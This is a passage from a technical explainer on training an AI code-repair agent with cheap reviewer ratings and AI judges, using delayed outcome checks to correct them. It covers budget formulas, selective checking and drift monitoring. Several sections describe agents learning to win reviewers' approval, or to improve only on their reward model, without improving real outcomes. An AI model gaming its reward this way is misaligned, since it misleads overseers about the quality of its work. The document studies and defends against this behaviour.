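A critic can also score unfinished work, which would help a company that waits a month for each outcome. In one test, a length limit cut off about half of the attempts. The model trained on the critic's scores averaged 47.6% during training, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on real labels under the same limit, and it used 19% less computing time.

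With a much tighter limit, only 0.7% of attempts finished, and 21% of the attempts that the critic rewarded were correct. The success rate measured on training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but accuracy on the held-out tests, which allowed longer answers, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

Difficult problems can also make a predicted reward less reliable. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated an AI judge on about 1,000 labeled answers. A model trained with the judge scored 76.8% on the standard test, and one trained with the answer key scored 76.9%. When they trained only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the judge's average predicted chance of success was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The model trained with the judge then scored 74.1% and the one trained with the answer key scored 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company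 that built the judge, and the judge was about 15 times larger than the model it trained. A repair company would have to measure the same kind of error on its own hardest bugs, where successful repairs are rare and a predictor that overestimates success would reward many failures.

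## Spending ground-truth checks and watching for drift

Every method described so far needs outcomes, and the repair company has few of them because each one takes a month. The company has to decide how many repairs to check against ground truth, which ones to choose, and how to notice when training has changed its reviewers' bias.

### How many checks to buy

Suppose the company starts a new study and pays for both ratings and checks. It buys n checks and M ratings, including a rating for every checked repair. The earlier variance formula for the control variate then becomes

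$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sigma_Y^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{M}\right]$$

Let c_Y be the cost of a check, c_R the cost of a rating, and ν = M/n the number of ratings per check. A total budget of C buys C/(c_Y + νc_R) checks, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{C}\,(c_Y+\nu c_R)\left(1-\rho^2+\frac{\rho^2}{\nu}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on ν. One, νc_R(1 − ρ²), grows with ν, and the other, c_Yρ²/ν, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

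$$\nu^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_Y}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, which goes back to a 2016 result, to divide a budget between expensive and cheap robot data.

If the correlation is 0.5 and a check costs 100 times as much as a rating, the best mix is about six ratings per check. This mix costs the company 16% less than getting the same precision from checks alone, and the saving would rise to only 25% if ratings were free.

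| Correlation | Cost of a check, in ratings | Best number of ratings per check | Saving over checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 3.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | None (costs 5% more) |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5.8 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 18 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 9.8 | 39% |

Liu and colleagues point out that the formula gives the best mix of checks and ratings for someone who uses the control variate, but that checks alone may still be cheaper, as the second row shows. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula recommends extra ratings once a check costs more than 3 times as much as a rating, but those ratings don't lower the total cost until a check costs about 14 times as much.

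The company's mix of 50 checks and 2,000 ratings is 40 ratings per check, which is far too many when a check costs 100 times as much as a rating. The same money would buy 70 checks and no ratings, with slightly lower variance (0.0034 against 0.0036). The best mix, about 66 checks and 380 ratings, would lower the variance to 0.0029. But if reviewers have to rate every repair anyway, the ratings cost nothing extra and the whole budget should go to checks.

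Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a similar rule for a correction that gives the cheap signal full weight. The best share of cases to check is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_Y^2-\text{MSE}}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the cheap signal and the outcome. Raw approvals disagree with outcomes on 23.4% of repairs, so the MSE is 0.234, almost as large as the outcomes' variance of 0.24. The rule would have the company check 62% of its repairs, and the ratings would save nothing. If the company first replaces each approval with 0.76 and each rejection with 0.22, the success rates of the two groups, the MSE falls to 0.18. The best share is then 17%, or one repair in six, as before.

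In practice, people may check less than these rules recommend. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) used an expensive AI judge as the trusted source, alongside a second judge that cost about a sixteenth as much. Under the paper's square-root rule, the expensive judge should have labeled about 17% of the cases, but it labeled only 5%. That was still enough to rank the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the expensive judge for every case. A company that only needs a ranking can therefore manage with fewer checks than one that needs a precise success rate.

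### Which repairs to check

The company has so far given every repair the same chance of a check. It can do better if some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best chance of checking a case is proportional to the typical size of its prediction error:

$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f(x))^2\mid x\right]}$$

Here x is what the company knows about a repair before the check, and f(x) is the repair's predicted outcome. If the formula gives a probability above 1 for the least predictable cases, the company should always check them.

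A reviewer's verdict doesn't help much with this choice. Approved and rejected repairs are almost equally hard to predict, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.42. The company needs other information, such as the size of the patch or how often the code has broken before.

Suppose a predictor that uses such information gives each repair in one half a 95% or a 5% chance of success, and each repair in the other half a 50% chance. The standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.22 in the predictable half and 0.50 in the other, so the company should use about 15 of its 50 checks on the predictable half and 35 on the rest. This lowers the variance by 13% compared with 25 checks on each half, so the 50 checks give as much precision as about 58 random ones.

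The company must then weight each checked repair's prediction error by the inverse of its probability of being checked. If each half contains 1,000 repairs, an error in the predictable half counts about 67 times and one in the other half about 29 times. Every repair needs some chance of being checked, even when its predicted success rate is very high. Suppose the company never checked repairs with a predicted success rate of 95%, and only 75% of them succeeded. If those repairs made up a third of the total, the estimated success rate for all repairs would be about 7 percentage points too high.

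The gains from selective checking depend on knowing where the cheap ratings are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often one chatbot's answers beat another's, using a small AI model as the cheap rater and a larger one as the trusted rater. They chose the settings for their checking rule based on comparisons of other chatbots. Selective checking reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget required by the trusted rater alone. But on these data it was only slightly better than random checking at the best fixed rate, because the small model's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't vary much. A rule given the small model's true errors often did considerably better.

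Bad estimates of uncertainty can also make selective checking worse than ignoring the predictions. Ma and Candès designed their labeling method, OPAL, to prevent this. It fits a smooth curve that maps estimated uncertainty to checking probability, rather than making the two strictly proportional, so a few bad estimates can't produce extreme weights. It chooses the curve that minimizes the estimated variance of the exact quantity the user wants to estimate.

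One test of OPAL used 19,596 chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were among patients under and over 40. With labels on 10–20% of the images, OPAL's estimate was nearly as precise as one made without predictions from three times as many randomly chosen labels. Part of this gain probably came from labeling more of the under-40 group, which made up only a fifth of the patients. The company could likewise check more cases of a rare type of bug without using any ratings.

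A test on breast cancer classification was harder because the classifier missed many cases in the smaller group. Checking in proportion to uncertainty barely helped there, but OPAL still brought a gain. In a simulation with groups of unequal size and a poor predictor, both uniform checking with predictions and checking in proportion to uncertainty gave wider intervals than the labels alone.

### Checks that help the agent choose

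An outcome can be hard to predict and still be useless for deciding what the agent should do. Suppose the company is choosing between two policies, one that always writes plain repairs and one that writes polished repairs for interface bugs only. Both write plain repairs for database bugs, so checking those repairs can't help the company choose, even if their outcomes are hard to predict.

The Audited Surrogate Bandit, the method that Lee and Kosorok built for a learner with a free early signal and a limited number of checks, takes this into account. For a comparison of two policies, they show that the best chance of a check is proportional to

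$$|g(x,a)|\;\tau(x,a,s)$$

The factor g measures how relevant an outcome is to the decision. It is zero if the outcome can't help distinguish the policies, and larger when the outcome comes from an action the learner rarely tries. The factor τ is the typical error in predicting the outcome after the learner has seen the early signal s, which here is the rating. If approved interface repairs succeed half the time and rejected ones 2% of the time, the company should check an approved repair about 3.6 times as often as a rejected one.

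Each round works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a weight on each candidate policy and picks an action according to those weights, with some random exploration.
2. It sets a probability of checking based on decision relevance.
3. It sees the rating and raises or lowers that probability, depending on how uncertain the outcome still is. The adjustments average out, so the expected number of checks stays the same.
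4. It estimates the outcome with the doubly robust formula described earlier.
5. It gives more weight to the policies that the estimate favors.

With K actions, N candidate policies, T rounds and B checks, Lee and Kosorok prove that the regret relative to the best candidate is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{T}{B}}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 repairs and 100 checks, the factor in brackets is 11. With 400 checks it is 6, so four times as many checks nearly halve the limit. The guarantee holds even if the outcome predictor is wrong, and they prove that no method can avoid the √(T/B) penalty in the worst case.

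They also prove that a learner can do much better if it sees the early signal before deciding whether to check. Suppose a free log shows whether any customer used the repaired code. If somebody did, one outcome is enough to identify the better of two strategies; otherwise, the outcome is uninformative. The log alone doesn't show which strategy is better. A learner that reads the log first can wait for an informative case, and its expected regret never exceeds half a repair. A learner that must decide before reading the log uses most of its checks on uninformative cases. With 10,000 repairs, 50 checks and one informative case in 100, its expected regret is at least 25 repairs in the worst case.

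In simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 checks, the full method had lower regret than versions that used only decision relevance or only uncertainty. Lee and Kosorok also tested it on video recommendations, where the early signal was whether a person watched for more than seven seconds and the outcome was the share of the video they watched. Using the early signal to choose checks helped most when the learner could check 4–8% of the rounds. It made little difference at 2%, because the learner used most of its checks getting started. The repair company checks 50 of 2,000 repairs, or 2.5%, so it would probably gain little from using the early signal this way until it can check more repairs.

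### Why a measured bias expires

The company measured a bias of +0.10 on repairs from one version of its agent. Training on ratings teaches the agent to make the kinds of repairs that reviewers overrate, so the reviewers' error rates can rise.

Old ratings can't fix this, however many the company has. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model unable to represent human judgments exactly learns the best compromise for the answers in its training data. Once the policy produces other answers, a different compromise would be better, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

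Suppose several weeks of training raise the approval rate from 0.70 to 0.85 while the success rate stays at 0.60. Reviewers now approve 95% of successes and 70% of failures, and their bias has risen from +0.10 to +0.25. The company needs outcomes to detect this, because a real improvement in the agent could raise approval by the same amount.

With n paired checks before the change and n after it, the standard error of the change in bias is

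$$\sqrt{\frac{0.226+0.248}{n}}$$

where the two numbers are the variances of the difference between rating and outcome in each round.

| Paired checks per round | Standard error of the change | Change of 0.15, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.126 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.069 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 165 | 0.054 | 2.8 | 80% |

With 30 checks per round, the company would usually fail to notice that the bias had more than doubled. Even with 100, it would miss the change about 40% of the time. If the bias was steady in earlier rounds, the company can pool them and compare 100 new pairs with 500 old ones, which raises the chance of detection to about 79%.

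If the company updates its agent every week but waits a month for outcomes, its latest measurement of bias is for an agent at least four versions old. It could update the agent less often or make smaller changes, so that the agent doesn't change much before the outcomes arrive.

A control variate stays unbiased under drift if the company uses fresh pairs and fresh ratings, although it saves less. In this example, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.34, so the largest possible saving drops from 25% to 12%. If the company instead subtracted the old bias of 0.10 from the new approval rate, it would report a success rate of 0.75, 15 percentage points too high.

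A company can also lose the ability to detect drift by trusting its cheap signal too much. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyzes a company that releases changes to an AI product without a trial on real users whenever an automatic evaluation improves enough. The company then learns real results only for the changes it was unsure about. If the evaluation stopped predicting real results for the changes released without a trial, the remaining trials could look exactly as before. The paper proposes running trials on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise release directly.

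A small shift in the rater can reverse a conclusion. In Schultzberg's example, an AI judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If it passes only 87% of the good answers from a new version, a true improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

### A monitoring routine

The company can watch for drift with a fixed routine:

1. **Draw fresh checks every round.** Repeat the paired-sample procedure on the current agent's work.
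2. **Keep some outcomes out of training.** Don't use them to train the agent, fit a reward model or choose w. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends independent tests of this kind, because an agent can improve on the reward model it trained with and on nothing else.
3. **Set a limit on the rise in bias before training starts.**
4. **Set w to zero if the company can't show that the rise is below the limit.** Restore the ratings only after a new measurement.

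The company can set the limit using the earlier bound on lost performance. If training has raised the combined reward, the success rate can't have fallen by more than w times the rise in bias. With w = 0.20 and a 0.15 rise in bias, the success rate can have fallen by at most 3 percentage points, so a company that will accept no larger fall would set its limit at 0.15. The bound doesn't count improvements the agent missed while learning to win approval, so a cautious company would choose a lower limit.

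In the fourth step, the company cuts the ratings unless it is 95% confident that the rise is below 0.15. With 100 new pairs and 500 old ones, that would require a measured rise of less than about 0.06. This rule would cut the ratings needlessly in about 11% of rounds with no drift, but would miss a true rise of 0.15 only about 6% of the time. Waiting for a statistically significant rise would cause fewer false alarms but miss the same drift about a fifth of the time. The cautious rule makes more sense because a miss lets the agent go on learning to please reviewers, whereas a false alarm only slows learning for a while.

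Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run in 20 independent rounds, has a 64% chance of at least one. If an alarm leads to a major step, such as going back to an older agent, the company can use an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of a false alarm across all rounds. One kind works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed, and it raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches 20 times the starting amount. If nothing has changed, the money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most 1 in 20.

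*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with AI judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. The error guarantee held in all three settings because it depends on random human checks, so bad judges only raise the number of checks needed.

The company may also want to know whether its reviewers have changed or its agent has. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed set of old cases with trusted labels that the current AI judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the cases never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge. The repair company could test its reviewers the same way by mixing old repairs with known outcomes into their work, as long as the reviewers don't recognize them. If bias rises on new repairs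 but not on old ones, the agent is the more likely cause.

Good monitoring data can also show that the gap between rewards and the truth is stable. Agnihotri and Kapoor had the correct answer to every problem in their training runs, so they could check their judge's rewards on all 25,600 answers per run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps. A steady gap is much less worrying than a growing one. The repair company can't measure its gap this precisely, because it has outcomes for only a sample of its repairs.

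### An automatic switch-off

Liu and colleagues built MFPG-PPO, a method that stops using data from a simplified simulator when the data don't help. It trains robots with a few runs on a real machine or in a detailed simulator, and many runs in the simplified simulator. It uses the simplified runs as a control variate for the training gradient, with a coefficient c that plays the role of λ.

To make the two kinds of run correlate, the method pairs each expensive run with a cheap one that starts from the same state and uses the same random variation in its actions. It applies the correction only if the data pass two checks:

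- The correlation between the paired runs must differ from zero at 90% confidence. On the real robot, which supplies only four pairs per update, the method combines evidence from up to four recent updates.
- The corrected values must vary less than the uncorrected ones.

If either check fails, the method sets c to zero and learns from the expensive runs alone for that update.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot, using four tasks and four amounts of expensive data. It beat training on the expensive data alone in 14 of the 16 settings and was never clearly worse. On the hardest task, with the smallest amount of expensive data, it did as well as ordinary training with 16 times as much. A version that also used the cost formula to divide its budget beat training on the expensive data alone in all 16 settings.

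They then trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, starting from a policy that succeeded 40% of the time. After 80 updates of four attempts each, the arm succeeded 91.7% of the time with MFPG-PPO and 55.0% with real attempts alone. Each method had only three training runs, but the worst run with MFPG-PPO (90%) beat the best run without it (70%).

The switch-off contributed to these results. Versions without it made the gradient noisier in most updates, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. In one setting, learning collapsed when the researchers removed both the switch-off and the repeated re-estimation of c, but removing only one did less harm. On the easier tasks, methods that simply trusted the cheap simulator gained more than this more cautious method.

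The repair company can copy the fallback but needs a different trigger for it. These checks detect noise, because the control variate already removes most of the low-fidelity simulator's bias. Ratings used in a reward could pass both checks while their bias grew, since reviewers who overrate persuasive patches may still be right often enough for their ratings to correlate with outcomes. A company that adds ratings to the reward therefore has to test for bias directly.

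### Warning signs

Different kinds of drift call for different responses.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while outcomes stay flat | The agent is learning to win approval | Set w to zero, return to an earlier version of the agent, and inspect approved repairs that failed |
| Correlation between ratings and outcomes falls | Ratings have become less informative, or nearly all repairs now succeed | Re-estimate λ and spend more of the budget on checks |
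| Disagreement is concentrated in one type of repair | A bias gap | Check more repairs of that type and stop using ratings to compare it with others |
| Ratings of the anchor set change | The reviewers have changed | Review their instructions and measure the bias again |

The first sign is easy to miss if the company's only test is collecting more approval ratings, as happened with GPT-4o. It can also appear by chance when the company has few outcomes, so the cautious rule for cutting w should apply here too.

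When disagreement is concentrated in one type, the company might want to remove ratings from the reward for only that type. This is safe if the type is a kind of bug, which the agent doesn't choose. If the type is a style of repair, removing its ratings creates a new bias gap. With w = 0.20 and reviewers overrating plain repairs by 0.10, plain repairs would keep a bonus of 0.02, while polished repairs would get none. It is simpler to remove the ratings from both styles until the company has measured the gap.

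Someone should also read the repairs, because a new problem may not fit any type that the company tracks. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people label about 300 AI-written explanations a week. The sample covers explanations that the AI judge accepted, sent back for revision or dropped, and includes extra ones for new titles, where drift is most likely. During a large trial, the judge's agreement with people stayed within the accepted range every week, but reviewers kept finding kinds of failure that did not show up in the agreement scores.
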